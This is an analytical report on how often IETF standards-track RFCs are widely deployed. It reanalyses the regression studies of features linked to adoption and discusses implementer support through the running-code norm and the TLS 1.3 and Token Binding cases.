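The 60% is also a rate for RFCs rather than protocols, and one protocol can have many RFCs. APNIC counted 193 standards-track RFCs with "IPv6" in the title. Many RFCs extend something people already run, which probably makes adoption easier, so the rate for entirely new protocols may be lower.

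### The set of 251 RFCs

The same research group built a second collection of RFCs to study which features are associated with success. Nikkhah, Mangal, Dovrolis and Guérin analysed about 250 of them in *A Statistical Exploration of Protocol Adoption* (2017). According to Guérin's slides, the group started with about 2,500 Proposed and Internet Standards and sampled each of the IETF's six technical areas in proportion to its size. For example, applications and real-time communication made up about 30% of the total, and transport about 8%. This produced about 450 RFCs, of which 251 remained after a step the slides call "cleanup".

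The slides do not explain what the cleanup removed. The researchers may have dropped documents that did not really specify a protocol, which would make the success rate more meaningful. They may also have dropped RFCs whose use they could not determine. Those RFCs would probably be obscure and less successful than the rest, so omitting them would make the rate too high.

To see how much this could matter, we need the number of successes among the 251. It follows from a score that McQuistin and colleagues published when they reused the labels. They tested a trivial model that predicts success for every RFC and reported an F1 score of 0.757. F1 combines precision (the share of predicted successes that are real) with recall (the share of real successes that the model finds). This model finds every success, so its recall is 1, and its precision is simply the success rate, p:

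F1 = 2p / (1 + p) = 0.757, which gives p = 0.609

That is 153 of the 251 RFCs. The rate for the original 450 depends on the 199 that the researchers dropped (own calculations):

- If none of them succeeded, the rate is 153/450, or 34%.
- If they succeeded as often as the others, it is 61%.
- If all of them succeeded, it is 352/450, or 78%.

The overall rate would be below half only if fewer than 72 (36%) of the dropped RFCs were successes, which is possible if most of them were obscure.

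The 61% rate among the 251 adds little support for the 60% estimate. Guérin describes the study as "case control", a design in which researchers collect successes and failures to compare them and can choose how many of each to include. A medical study of 100 patients and 100 healthy people, for example, does not show that half the population is ill. If the group picked successes and failures to match the 60% they had already found, the agreement is not evidence for the estimate. The estimate therefore rests on the random sample of 200. The 34% and 78% bounds would apply to that sample only if the researchers had also dropped a similar share of it.

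Newer RFCs may also have succeeded less often, judging by McQuistin and colleagues' scores. For the 155 RFCs with detailed IETF records, which generally start in 2001, the trivial model's F1 score implies 88 successes, or 57%. That leaves 65 successes among the other 96, or 68% (own calculations). The gap could be due to chance. It also depends on a single F1 score that may be wrong, because a companion score for the same RFCs does not match it.

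### How the experts judged success

McQuistin and colleagues describe the labels as expert judgements of whether an RFC saw widespread, "largely commercial" uptake. The labels may therefore understate the adoption of protocols for research networks or other non-commercial users. McQuistin and colleagues also suggest that the labels may be biased towards use in North America and Europe.

Mistakes in both directions would mostly cancel out. If the experts misjudged one success in ten and one failure in ten, an observed rate of 60% would mean a true rate of 62.5% (own calculation). A consistent bias would matter more. If they wrongly judged that a tenth of all RFCs were not widely deployed, and made no other mistakes, the true rate would be 70%.

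Some of the RFCs may also have needed more time. The labelled set runs from 1983 to 2011, so the newest had been out for about six years when the 2017 paper appeared. That is near the low end of the 5 to 10 years that Thaler and Aboba advise waiting. IPv6 took longer. The IETF published the first IPv6 specification in December 1995, and the protocol would still have looked like a failure in 2005, since Guérin describes its use as marginal until 2009. By 2018, about 28% of the 1,000 most popular websites supported it.

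Levä and Suomi, in *Framework for analyzing feasibility of Internet protocols*, write that most IETF protocols fail to achieve their goals because of limited adoption. They start their analysis of adopters' incentives from this claim rather than deriving it. The claim doesn't entirely contradict the view that most protocols succeed, because a protocol can be widely adopted and still fall short of what its designers wanted. Thaler and Aboba's definition of success requires both wide adoption and meeting the designers' goals, so the success rate by their definition would be lower than 60%.

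A reasonable central estimate is that 60% of standards-track RFCs are widely deployed, though anything from 50% to 70% is plausible. The true figure may be lower, mainly because of the unexplained cleanup, or higher, mainly because some RFCs are slow to be deployed.

### What became of 20 RFCs from 2018

Huitema looked at deployment in more detail for the random sample of 20 RFCs from 2018, partly by asking their authors whether anyone had implemented or used them. The table shows the 15 that received a rating.

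| RFC | Status | Deployment | What Huitema learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLS 1.3 | Proposed Standard | High | 21 implementations; major browsers use it |
| WebSockets over HTTP/2 | Proposed Standard | High | Several implementations, including Firefox and Chrome |
| CUBIC, a method for controlling how fast computers send data | Informational | High | Already in Linux and other major operating systems |
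| Extension to the OSPFv3 routing protocol | Proposed Standard | Medium | All router vendors had implemented it or were going to |
| Token Binding, which ties login credentials to a secure connection | Proposed Standard | Medium | Web references point to several development projects |
| TLS extension for Token Binding | Proposed Standard | Medium | Some implementers lost interest |
| Tests for network controllers | Informational | Medium | Benchmarking products include the methods |
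| Use cases for a routing technique | Informational | Medium | Nobody implements the RFC itself, but many implement the technique |
| Registry of identifiers for encryption algorithms | Informational | Medium | No details |
| Retirement of two weak encryption methods | Best Current Practice | Some | Major software is removing them very slowly |
| Multicast for LISP, a routing system | Experimental | Some | The authors wrote implementations while they worked on the draft |
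| IPv6 update to a framework for measuring networks | Informational | Some | A formal requirement prompted it, with little outside interest |
| Format for storing encryption keys | Informational | One | The author knew only of GnuTLS, the software it describes |
| Password-based security for TLS | Informational | One | No details |
| Traffic replication for TRILL, a network protocol | Proposed Standard | One | At least one partial implementation |

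Huitema could not determine the use of four others: another TRILL extension, a framework for managing network traffic, a data model for private networks, and an addition to Internet telephone signalling. The twentieth was an opinion piece about DNS and contained nothing to deploy.

Huitema warns that the sample is too small to calculate ratios, so it cannot confirm or contradict the 60% estimate, but it does show why such an estimate is hard to make. Eight of the 20 RFCs were Proposed Standards. Of those, two had high deployment, three had medium deployment, one had a single implementation, and two were unknown. Leaving aside the two unknowns, there were two successes if only high deployment counts and five if medium deployment counts too. Huitema also collected this information within about three years of the RFCs' publication, when it was too early to call any of them a failure.

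An RFC is not always the reason a technology is widely deployed. Researchers described CUBIC in 2005, and Linux included it soon afterwards, more than a decade before the RFC. Huitema could not say whether publishing the RFC led to any new implementations, although several operating systems took bug fixes from its text.

For the samples of 20 RFCs from 2008 and 1998, Huitema recorded publication times and citations but did not rate deployment. The RFC Editor's *RFC Status Changes*, the official list of RFCs whose rank has changed, covers four of the 20 from 1998:

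- A one-time password system became an Internet Standard in 2000.
- An IPv6 address format became Historic in 2003.
- Rules for certificates in an early version of S/MIME, a system for encrypting email, became Historic in 2010.
- A procedure for choosing the IETF's leaders became Informational.

The other 16 have kept their original status, which reveals very little about whether anyone uses them.

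### Why citations are a poor substitute

Huitema found only a loose link between how often an RFC is cited and how widely it is deployed, although citations would be a much easier way to measure success. In October 2019 the academic search engine Semantic Scholar listed 418 citations for TLS 1.3 and 25 for CUBIC. No other RFC in the 2018 sample had more than four. WebSockets over HTTP/2 had one citation despite being in two major browsers, while the password-based TLS method had four citations and one implementation.

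Academics cite what interests them, which may not be what network operators use. Researchers took part in developing TLS 1.3, which helps explain its high citation count. The most cited RFC in the 2008 sample, with 138 citations, belongs to an experimental system for networks with long delays. Researchers have studied the system extensively, but it carries very little Internet traffic.

Citations also tend to go to the first document about an idea, even after a newer one has replaced it. A 1998 RFC on blocking packets with forged addresses had 982 citations, including 61 from 2018 and 2019, although the IETF had replaced it in May 2000. Authors often cite the original WebSocket specification but rarely its HTTP/2 update, so citation counts cannot show which version developers use.

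Citations from other RFCs may be a more useful sign of deployment. McQuistin and colleagues found that RFCs that received more of these citations in their first year were more likely to be deployed, but found no clear link between academic citations and deployment.

Huitema also tried counting web search results. Google returned 2,430 results for RFC 8441 (WebSockets over HTTP/2), reflecting some practical use that academic citations missed. But it returned only 67 for the OSPFv3 extension, the fewest in the sample, even though router vendors were widely adopting it. Bing returned 59,500 results for RFC 8441, including an unrelated page for a rugby jersey shop whose phone number ended in 8441.

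### How few RFCs become Internet Standards

Promotion to Internet Standard is a much stricter measure because it requires proven interoperability as well as wide use. Such promotion is rare, according to APNIC's count from April 2016.

| Rank | RFCs | Share of the standards track |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed Standard | 3,045 | 92% |
| Draft Standard, a middle level that the IETF abolished in 2011, though some older RFCs still held it | 141 | 4% |
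| Internet Standard | 106 | 3% |

Newer RFCs had replaced seven of the 106, and 42 of the remaining 99 dated from the 1980s. APNIC's list included no Internet Standards from 2010 or 2015, and at most four from any year in between.

The share has probably changed little since then. In August 2026, the RFC Editor's *STD INDEX* (2026), the official list of Internet Standards, had 113 RFCs under its first 92 STD numbers and a smaller number of later entries. RFC numbers have risen by about 2,060 since APNIC's count. If 46% of those newer documents are on the standards track, there are now about 4,240 standards-track RFCs, and the 113 are 2.7% of them (own estimate). Including the later entries would bring the share closer to 3%.

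This is far below 60%, mainly because many authors see no reason to seek promotion. APNIC argues that the wider industry treats Proposed Standards as good enough and that much of the Internet runs on them. TLS 1.0, for example, protected web traffic for many years and was still a Proposed Standard when the IETF reclassified it as Historic in 2021.

A widely used protocol can also have features that aren't ready for promotion. When the IETF considered promoting IPv6 to Internet Standard in 2016, APNIC cited a report that networks were dropping 30% to 40% of packets that used IPv6's method for splitting large packets. APNIC took this as a sign that the method was not yet mature. IPv6 became an Internet Standard in July 2017, more than 21 years after its first specification.

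APNIC compares an Internet Standard to a "tombstone" for a technology that has stopped changing. On that view, people still improving a protocol have good reason to leave it as a Proposed Standard. *On Popularity versus Quality* (Cridland, 2013) distinguishes approving a specification because it is well written from approving it because it is widely deployed. Promotion to Internet Standard requires both, so a low promotion rate is not evidence of low use.

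A high rank also doesn't guarantee that a protocol is still in use. The list of Internet Standards includes the Quote of the Day Protocol from 1983 and rules for running the Internet over ARCNET, an old type of office network. Unused specifications can remain at the lowest level, Proposed Standard, for years. In March 2006, the IETF moved at least 44 of them to Historic, including a set of four for secure email. But Historic status is not a reliable sign of failure, because HTML 2.0 and the first version of the PNG image format also have it.

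## Which features of a protocol go with deployment?

The success rate for standards-track RFCs is about 60% overall, but it varies widely between kinds of RFC. In one labelled sample, about four in five of the RFCs that replaced an older one came into wide use, compared with only one in four of those that needed adoption across the whole Internet. Case studies and two statistical analyses have looked for such patterns, and they agree on the main points.

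### Lessons from eight case studies

Thaler and Aboba identify seven factors that help a protocol succeed at first:

- **Positive net value.** The benefits outweigh the costs, which can include new hardware, retraining and changes to how a company charges its customers. Ideally this is true for every organisation that has to change something.
- **Incremental deployability.** Early adopters gain something even if the rest of the Internet does not support the protocol.
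- **Open code.** Anyone can get a working implementation for free.
- **Freedom from restrictions.** Nobody has to pay patent royalties, for example.
- **An open specification.** Anyone can read it, and a stable version exists.
- **Open maintenance.** Everyone affected can take part in later changes.
- **Good technical design.** The protocol is simple, modular and robust, and its specification is clear.

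Thaler and Aboba consider the first two factors the most important. Open code and specifications become important when competing proposals offer similar value and are equally easy to deploy. Good design matters least at this stage, and they say many successful protocols would fail the IESG's review today. Three further factors affect whether a protocol becomes wildly successful: room for extensions, no hard limit on scale, and enough protection against attacks.

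The table condenses their judgements on the main protocol in each case.

| Protocol | Clear net value? | Incrementally deployable? | Open code early on? | Technical design | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP with HTML, for web pages | Yes | Yes | Partly | Fair | Success |
| IPv4, the older Internet addressing protocol | Yes | No | Yes | Fair | Success |
| SSH, for secure remote login | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fair | Success |
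| RADIUS, for checking network logins | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fair | Success |
| NAT, which lets several devices share an address | Yes | Yes | Yes | Fair | Success |
| WEP, an early form of Wi-Fi encryption | Yes | Yes | No | Poor | Success |
| Inter-domain multicast | Unclear | No | Yes | Debatable | Failure |
| WAP, an early system for the web on phones | Unclear | No | No | Poor | Failure |

None of the six successful protocols had a design better than "fair". IPX arguably had a better design than IPv4, and TACACS+ a better one than RADIUS, but both lost. Thaler and Aboba attribute both defeats mainly to the winners' openness. IPv4 succeeded even though it couldn't be deployed incrementally, because the network was still small enough for everyone to switch at once.

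Multicast shows why it matters whether those who must support a protocol also benefit from it. It mostly benefited applications, but the owners of every router along the path had to support it. Developers instead sent a separate copy of a stream to each receiver, which used more bandwidth but required changes only to the applications.

Eight cases are too few to show how much each factor changes a protocol's chances. Thaler and Aboba also chose the cases to illustrate their conclusions. They already knew how each protocol had turned out when they judged its value, which could have made it easier to conclude that the failed ones never offered enough.

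### The regression on 251 RFCs

*A Statistical Exploration of Protocol Adoption* tested similar ideas on the 251 RFCs that experts had labelled as successes or failures. The researchers also classified each RFC by the following features:

- **Type:** a new protocol without an incumbent, a new protocol with one, a backward-compatible extension, or an extension that does not work with the earlier version.
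- **Scope:** how much of the Internet has to change. With end-to-end scope, only the two ends of a connection need the protocol. With unbounded scope, the whole Internet may need it. The other two categories are local and bounded.
- **Added value:** whether the protocol makes other protocols more useful, especially those that run on top of it.
- **Changes to others:** whether existing protocols have to change.
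- **Improvements:** whether it improves scalability, security or performance, each recorded separately.
- **Network effect:** whether its value to each user rises as more people use it.
- **Area:** which of the IETF's six technical areas it belongs to.

They used logistic regression, which relates these features to the odds of success, meaning the number of successes for each failure. If p is the probability of success, the model is:

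ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Each x is a feature, usually 1 if the RFC has it and 0 if not. Each β is the change in the log of the odds when that feature increases by 1 and the others stay the same. A β of 0.69 doubles the odds, which would raise a 50% chance to 67%.

Guérin explains that the group added and removed features step by step, keeping those with a p-value below 0.1. The p-value is the probability of seeing a pattern at least as strong if the feature made no difference. The group also tried a second selection rule that penalises extra features, and introduced errors into the classifications to see whether the results held.

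Across all 251 RFCs, adding value to higher-level protocols strongly raised the odds of success, while facing an incumbent or breaking compatibility with an earlier version lowered them. The group then divided the RFCs into three pairs of statistically similar areas.

| Areas | Features that raised the odds | Features that lowered the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Applications and security | Adding value to higher-level protocols | An incumbent or an incompatible extension; a need for Internet-wide adoption |
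| Internet and transport | Adding value to higher-level protocols | The same, and a need to change other protocols |
| Operations and routing | Improving security and scalability | None found |

These results are intuitive. A network operator can often deploy a routing or management protocol inside one network, so outside adoption matters less. But the separate analyses had little data. If the 251 RFCs were spread across areas in the same proportions as the group's original sample, the first pair had about 108 RFCs and the other two had about 70 each (own calculation). An analysis of 70 RFCs could easily miss a real effect.

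A preliminary study from the same group, *Why didn't my (great!) protocol get adopted?* (Nikkhah, Dovrolis and Guérin, 2015), suggests that some effects depend on the type of protocol. Backward compatibility was key for extensions and new versions but not for new protocols, where adding value to others mattered most. Improved performance was the most important factor for protocols that carry traffic rather than control where it goes. Security extensions were the most likely to fail among new application and transport protocols, although the later analysis found that improving security helped in operations and routing.

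#### How well the model predicts

The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is a standard measure of how well a model predicts. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

The 2017 model had an AUC of 0.67, which means that given one RFC that succeeded and one that didn't, it ranked the successful one higher about two-thirds of the time. McQuistin and colleagues rebuilt it and got 0.65. Its F1 score was 0.762, barely above the 0.757 from predicting that every RFC succeeds. The features help predict whether an RFC will succeed, but predictions based on all of them would still often be wrong.

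The absolute probabilities from such a model need more caution than its comparisons. The study's case-control design may have fixed the share of successes, which would affect the constant β₀ and therefore every predicted probability, including the best-known one, a 1.5% chance of success for IPv6. Fixing that share would not distort the odds ratio between two kinds of RFC, provided that successes and failures were each sampled fairly.

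### Adding authors, emails and citations

McQuistin and colleagues wanted to know whether the process that produced an RFC helps to predict its deployment. They worked with the 155 labelled RFCs that had detailed IETF records, and expanded the list to 177 candidate features. The additions fall into three groups:

- **Document features** include the number of drafts, days to publication, pages, citations and topics. They also include whether the RFC updates or replaces an earlier one, and how often each page uses words such as "MUST" and "SHOULD", which set requirements for implementers.
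- **Author features** include the number of authors, their continents and employers, and whether any had written an RFC before.
- **Email features** include how often people mentioned the draft and how many messages its authors received from newcomers and from experienced participants.

There were more features than RFCs, so an unrestricted model could fit almost any pattern. The researchers therefore kept the five most informative of 50 topics and the five most informative of 54 email features, and dropped features that largely duplicated others. They then added features to the model one at a time, choosing whichever raised the AUC most, and stopped at 19 features, when no other feature raised it further.

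The models were tested by leave-one-out cross-validation, in which each of the 155 RFCs is predicted by a model fitted to the other 154.

| Model for the 155 RFCs | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Predict success every time | 0.500 | 0.724 |
| Features from the 2017 study, after selection | 0.620 | 0.690 |
| Expanded features, without step-by-step selection | 0.724 | 0.728 |
| Expanded features, after selection | 0.822 | 0.820 |
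| Decision tree with expanded features, after selection | 0.838 | 0.822 |

A decision tree sorts RFCs through a series of questions about their features. The other models, apart from the first, are logistic regressions. The sample contains 88 × 67 = 5,896 possible pairs of one success and one failure. A model with an AUC of 0.620 ranks about 3,660 of those pairs correctly, and one with an AUC of 0.838 ranks about 4,940 correctly (own calculation).

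### The success rates behind the coefficients

McQuistin and colleagues also published a coefficient and p-value for each feature. These look like the output of a single regression, in which each coefficient would take account of all the other features. In fact, they seem to come from separate models, each with one feature and no constant:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = βx

For a yes/no feature, β is then simply the log odds of success among the RFCs that have it. Three things support this reading (own analysis):

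1. The coefficients barely change when most of the features are removed. In a joint model they would shift. The one exception, 1.5315 against 0.531 for replacing an older RFC, looks like a missing digit, since the p-values are identical.
2. The coefficients match ratios of small whole numbers. For RFCs with an author in Asia, it is −0.8755, which is ln(5/12). That means 5 successes and 12 failures, and the paper gives the number of such RFCs as 17.
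3. The p-values match the same counts. The standard error for 5 successes and 12 failures is √(1/5 + 1/12) = 0.532. Dividing −0.8755 by 0.532 gives −1.645, for which the p-value is 0.100, exactly as published.

This makes it possible to calculate success rates that the paper does not give. It also means that each p-value tests whether the group's success rate differs from 50%, because a coefficient of zero corresponds to even odds. Comparing each group with the other RFCs would be more useful, since 57% of the whole sample succeeded.

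For RFCs that add value to other protocols, the published p-value is 0.009, but I calculate about 0.04 from the counts that the coefficient implies, which is much weaker evidence. Those counts are 35 successes out of 51 (68.6%) for these RFCs and 53 out of 104 (51.0%) for the rest. The gap is 17.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 8.5 points if there is no real difference.

New protocols succeeded in 33 of 51 cases (65%) without an incumbent and in 9 of 20 (45%) with one. Comparing the two groups directly gives a p-value of about 0.13, so the incumbent's effect is less clear than it may appear from the published p-values of 0.039 and 0.655. A real 20-point gap would matter a great deal to a new protocol, but these 71 RFCs are too few to establish one.

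The next table compares each group with all the other RFCs in the sample. Apart from the published p-values, the figures are own calculations.

| Feature | Success with it | Success among the rest | Published p-value | Recalculated p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces an older RFC | 37 of 45 (82%) | 51 of 110 (46%) | 0.001 | Below 0.001 |
| Internet-wide (unbounded) scope | 5 of 20 (25%) | 83 of 135 (61%) | 0.033 | 0.002 |
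| Adds value to other protocols | 35 of 51 (69%) | 53 of 104 (51%) | 0.009 | 0.04 |
| End-to-end scope | 36 of 56 (64%) | 52 of 99 (53%) | 0.035 | 0.16 |
| New protocol without an incumbent | 33 of 51 (65%) | 55 of 104 (53%) | 0.039 | 0.16 |
| New protocol with an incumbent | 9 of 20 (45%) | 79 of 135 (59%) | 0.655 | 0.26 |
| Improves scalability | 12 of 17 (71%) | 76 of 138 (55%) | 0.100 | 0.22 |
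| Has an author in Asia | 5 of 17 (29%) | 83 of 138 (60%) | 0.100 | 0.02 |

The "rest" column depends on the total of 88 successes. The companion score of 0.379 conflicts with this total, but it is probably a copying error, because no whole number of successes out of 155 gives that score and it is the correct score for the full set of 251.

#### Replacing an older RFC

This is the strongest pattern in the table, but it is weak evidence about new ideas. McQuistin and colleagues take it as a sign that the IETF is good at recognising and maintaining protocols that people use. If so, many of these 37 successes were protocols that had already succeeded when the new RFC appeared. RFCs that only updated an older one, leaving the original in force, had a much more ordinary success rate of 12 in 21 (57%, own calculation).

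The two kinds of new protocol together succeeded in 42 of 71 cases (59%), compared with 46 of 84 (55%) for extensions (own calculations), even though an extension starts with an existing user base. However, some RFCs labelled "new" may have replaced earlier versions of the same protocol. If all 45 replacements had that label, only 5 of the other 26 new protocols would have succeeded. The true overlap is probably much smaller, but results for one feature at a time are not enough to calculate it.

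#### Scope and compatibility

The result for Internet-wide scope agrees with Thaler and Aboba's emphasis on incremental deployment. It is also stronger than the published p-value suggests, because that value is based on comparing the 25% rate with 50%, and the rate for the other RFCs was 61%. But with only 20 cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be from 11% to 47% (own calculation).

Compatibility shows a similar pattern. Backward-compatible extensions succeeded in 44 of 75 cases (59%). If each RFC has only one type, the remaining nine were incompatible extensions, and two of them succeeded (own calculations). Nine cases are too few to prove much on their own, but the regression on the full set of 251 gives a result in the same direction.

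### How the results compare with the case studies

Thaler and Aboba's two leading factors have rough equivalents in the regressions. Added value covers the benefits in net value but not the costs. Scope, compatibility and changes to other protocols all affect whether early adopters can benefit before everyone else adopts the protocol. McQuistin and colleagues therefore say their results broadly support the earlier conclusions.

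The weak overall results for scalability and security are also consistent with Thaler and Aboba's view that these mattered mainly for wild success, since the regressions did not distinguish wild success from ordinary success. Of the 37 RFCs that improved security, 22 (59%) succeeded, which is close to the average (own calculation). Operations and routing are the exception, perhaps because people who run large networks deal with scale and security every day.

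Sources differ on how much the quality of a specification matters. RFCs with more requirement words, such as "MUST", per page were somewhat more likely to succeed (p = 0.083). McQuistin and colleagues suggest that clear requirements lead to robust software that works together. Thaler and Aboba give clarity little weight in initial success, and point out that NAT spread despite an incomplete specification. But counting requirement words is a crude way to measure clarity, and authors may write more detailed requirements when they already expect people to implement the protocol.

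The regressions cannot test the factors related to openness, so they provide no evidence against Thaler and Aboba on those factors. Anyone can read any RFC, so there is no closed group for comparison, and neither study recorded whether free code existed or whether patents restricted its use.

Hindsight may also bias the experts' classifications, as it does the case studies. The 2017 group recorded success and added value in the same exercise, and a widely used protocol is likely to look more valuable than an unused one, so the link between success and added value could be partly circular. Whether one RFC replaces another is less open to this bias because it is officially recorded.

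### Why an AUC of 0.84 is probably too high

The model's accuracy on new RFCs would almost certainly be lower than the published figure, mainly because the researchers seem to have chosen its features using the same 155 RFCs on which they tested it. Leave-one-out testing is fair only if the omitted RFC has no influence on the model, including on the choice of features. McQuistin and colleagues describe a single selection procedure and do not mention repeating it for each omitted RFC.

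This problem grows with the number of features to choose from. Among 177 features with no connection to success, about nine would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance (own calculation), and a search for the largest improvement in AUC will tend to pick some of these. The expanded features gave an AUC of 0.724 before the step-by-step search and 0.822 after it, so selection accounts for much of the improvement. Even the 0.724 may be slightly high, because the researchers had already used the success labels to choose among topics and email features.

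The final model also has too many features for its data. It uses 19 features to distinguish 67 failures from 88 successes, which is about 3.5 failures per feature, while a common rule of thumb is to have at least ten. One feature marks RFCs for which the IETF's records don't show whether any author was in North America. Missing data cannot plausibly affect deployment, but it may be a proxy for something else, such as an RFC's age, or the feature may have been selected by chance.

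Citations from other RFCs in the first year after publication were among the strongest predictors of deployment, but they aren't available for a forecast made at publication. They may also be a result of deployment, since people write follow-up documents about protocols they are using. McQuistin and colleagues do not give an AUC without citations, so the accuracy of a forecast made at publication is unknown. Its AUC is probably between 0.62, the figure for the older features, and 0.84, the figure for the full model.

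The same caution applies to individual features. The researchers listed 48 coefficients and treated p-values of up to 0.1 as significant. About five would pass that threshold by chance, and 14 did. Of the features in the table above, replacing an older RFC would survive a strict correction for so many tests. Needing Internet-wide adoption would pass narrowly or fail, depending on the method, and the rest would fail.

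### Does author diversity matter?

McQuistin and colleagues conclude that most author features, including geographic and organisational diversity, had no significant effect on deployment. For geography, this is partly because they compared the success rate with 50% rather than with the rate for other RFCs. RFCs with authors on more than one continent succeeded in 19 of 42 cases (45%), which is not significantly different from 50% (published p-value 0.538). The other RFCs succeeded in 69 of 113 cases (61%). The difference between the two groups has a p-value of about 0.08 (own calculations), which would count as significant by the researchers' own threshold.

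Teams became more international over time, so RFCs from diverse teams may have a lower deployment rate partly because they had less time to spread before the experts judged them. The labels may also be biased towards North America and Europe, which could explain the low rate for RFCs with authors in Asia. McQuistin and colleagues also suggest that newer participants may need time to learn what makes a protocol deployable. The sample is too small to separate these explanations, so it doesn't show that diverse teams write less useful protocols.

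There is even less evidence about organisations. The researchers recorded whether an RFC's authors had different employers but published no coefficient for it, possibly because it overlapped too much with another feature. Of the 41 RFCs with an author from Cisco, 25 succeeded (61%, own calculation), which is only slightly above the average. These data don't show whether support from several companies helps a protocol, because a company can implement a protocol without employing any of the RFC's authors.

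### Later research

No later study appears to have repeated either regression with a new set of deployment labels. More recent work has concentrated on publication, which is much easier to measure. *Behind the drafts* (Ramirez, 2025) examined whether the timing of email conversations about drafts could predict publication, using 6,971 conversations between 2000 and 2023 with at least 30 messages each. Of these, 4,621 (66%) ended in an RFC, far above the rate for all drafts, because a draft that attracts 30 messages already has people's attention.

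In 2026, Marcelo Santos presented another analysis of drafts to the IRTF's *Research and Analysis of Standard-Setting Processes Research Group*. In preliminary results, adoption by a working group largely determined what happened to a draft, and some apparent differences between regions and technical areas changed once Santos accounted for adoption. Similar adjustments might change the deployment results, since features such as scope, type and age are probably correlated.

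Some of this work needs no new data. Guérin's slides link to the original classifications, and McQuistin and colleagues released their code in November 2021. A researcher could use these to count how many new protocols without an incumbent were really replacements, or to test the model without citations. But the labels cover only RFCs published up to 2011, so someone would have to judge the deployment of a new sample to find out whether the same features matter for more recent protocols.

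## How much do implementers matter?

Implementer support can mean three different things:

- **The number of independent implementations:** programs that different people wrote separately from the same specification.
- **The variety of organisations** behind those programs.
- **Control:** whether the implementers run enough of the network to switch the protocol on for ordinary users.

Several companies can support a protocol without producing several independent implementations, and a protocol with only one company behind it can still have wide reach. Microsoft now builds its Edge browser on Chromium, the open-source code behind Google's Chrome, so the two companies offer largely the same implementation. Google was at first the only company behind QUIC, a protocol for carrying web traffic, but it ran both a major browser and some of the busiest websites.

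No study appears to have tested whether the variety of implementers predicts deployment. The two regressions on labelled RFCs did not include data on implementers, and their results on author diversity concern only the people who wrote the documents. Huitema's 2018 sample includes details about implementations, but some of its deployment ratings are counts of implementations, so testing one against the other would be circular. The available evidence is the IETF's experience with implementation requirements and a few well-documented cases.

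### The "running code" norm

In *Running Code*, Huston (2021) traces the norm to a July 1992 talk by Dave Clark of MIT, who said that the IETF believed in "rough consensus and running code". Clark was contrasting the IETF with the makers of Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a rival set of network standards. Many governments had committed to buying OSI products, but the software was incomplete and it was doubtful whether different versions worked together. Meanwhile, anyone could get free, working code for the Internet's protocols from Berkeley.

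Running code in this sense is a test of whether two teams working only from the specification can write programs that communicate with each other. Passing the test doesn't mean that anyone will use the programs.

The IETF formally required implementations for promoting a standard, but not for publishing one. Under its 1996 rules, a Proposed Standard could become a Draft Standard, the next level, only if at least two independent implementations from different code bases worked together and the specification had been used successfully in practice. Few specifications reached that level. When the IETF abolished Draft Standards in 2011, it also stopped requiring a formal interoperability report, reasoning that widespread use was enough proof of interoperability.

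An Internet Standard still needs two interoperating implementations after this change, so Huston slightly overstates the case in writing that it avoids any formal requirement for running code. Few RFCs ever become Internet Standards, however, and the change did not bring a surge of promotions. Of the 122 RFCs that were Internet Standards in August 2021, 28 dated from the 2000s and 26 from the ten years after the change. The old reporting requirement was therefore probably not the main obstacle to promotion.

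### The 2021 dispute

At an IETF meeting in mid-2021, the SIDROPS working group, which covers secure routing operations, discussed whether to require two implementations of a draft before sending it to the IESG. This would have made implementation a condition for publishing a specification, rather than for later promoting it to a higher standards level.

Other groups already had very different habits. IDR, the group responsible for routing between networks, commonly asked for implementation reports, but not consistently. In DNSOP, the DNS operations group, some software vendors objected to the number of new features and refused to implement any draft until it became an RFC. A two-implementation rule there could cause a deadlock, because the group would need implementations before it could publish the RFC those vendors were waiting for.

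Huston sees merit in both positions. Requiring early implementations adds cost and effort, and the market can judge whether a standard is clear enough to use. But a specification that nobody can turn into working software is useless, and the IETF should not publish it. Huston would make running code part of a working group's review and attach notes on implementation experience to the RFC. He expected the SIDROPS proposal to add confusion, however, because that group deals with operations and does not develop protocols.

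Waiting for implementations can delay an RFC. The OSPFv3 routing extension in Huitema's sample took 1,871 days to become an RFC, about 60% longer than the average. Huitema attributes this to the complexity of the problem and the need to wait for implementations. Router vendors later adopted the extension, but the wait may not be why. Vendors that write code for an unfinished draft probably already intend to ship it, just as working groups tend to adopt drafts that already look promising.

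### TLS 1.3: many implementers, including the major browsers

TLS 1.3 had all three kinds of support, including the major browsers and the 21 implementations that Huitema counted. Trial deployments revealed problems when the specification was almost ready. The IETF published it in August 2018, and less than three years later Huitema reported that a large fraction of TLS connections used TLS 1.3.

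TLS 1.3 has since become the most common version of TLS. *Measurement Study of Post-Quantum Readiness of Internet* (2026) found TLS 1.3 on 16,779 domains and QUIC, which has TLS 1.3 built in, on 10,208 (31.89%). These figures imply a sample of about 32,000 domains, of which 84% supported TLS 1.3 if the two groups do not overlap (own calculation). Cloudflare (2025) reported that 52% of human web traffic used TLS 1.3 with encryption designed to resist future quantum computers, so the total share using TLS 1.3 must be at least that high.

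It is hard to say how much having 21 implementers contributed to TLS 1.3's success. Huitema counted them after publication, so some may have joined because the protocol was already succeeding. TLS 1.3 also replaced an older version of a widely used protocol, and such replacements succeeded 82% of the time in the labelled sample. The implementers included the makers of major browsers, so we can't separate the effect of having many implementers from the effect of having some who control major browsers.

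### Token Binding: several implementations, but switched off

Websites usually recognise a logged-in user by a token, such as a cookie, that the browser sends with each request. Anyone who steals the token can pose as the user. Token Binding ties the token to a secret key on the user's device, so that it does not work on any other device.

Token Binding had good support on paper, but Google left it switched off by default in Chrome. The approval notice for the IETF's *Token Binding over HTTP* reported multiple implementations that had gone through informal interoperability tests, and the final RFC (Popov, Nystroem et al., 2018) had authors from both Microsoft and Google. Chromium's *Intent to Ship* announced plans to turn the feature on in version 52, and a second notice moved this to version 58, but neither plan won approval.

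The IESG approved the core Token Binding specifications on 20 July 2018. Twelve days later, Harper (2018) announced the removal of the code from Chrome in *Intent to Remove*. Harper co-wrote the HTTP specification, which the IETF published that October along with the core documents. Three weeks after the removal notice, a Microsoft employee posting as EricStarker (2018) was still celebrating progress on the standards in *It's Time for Token Binding*.

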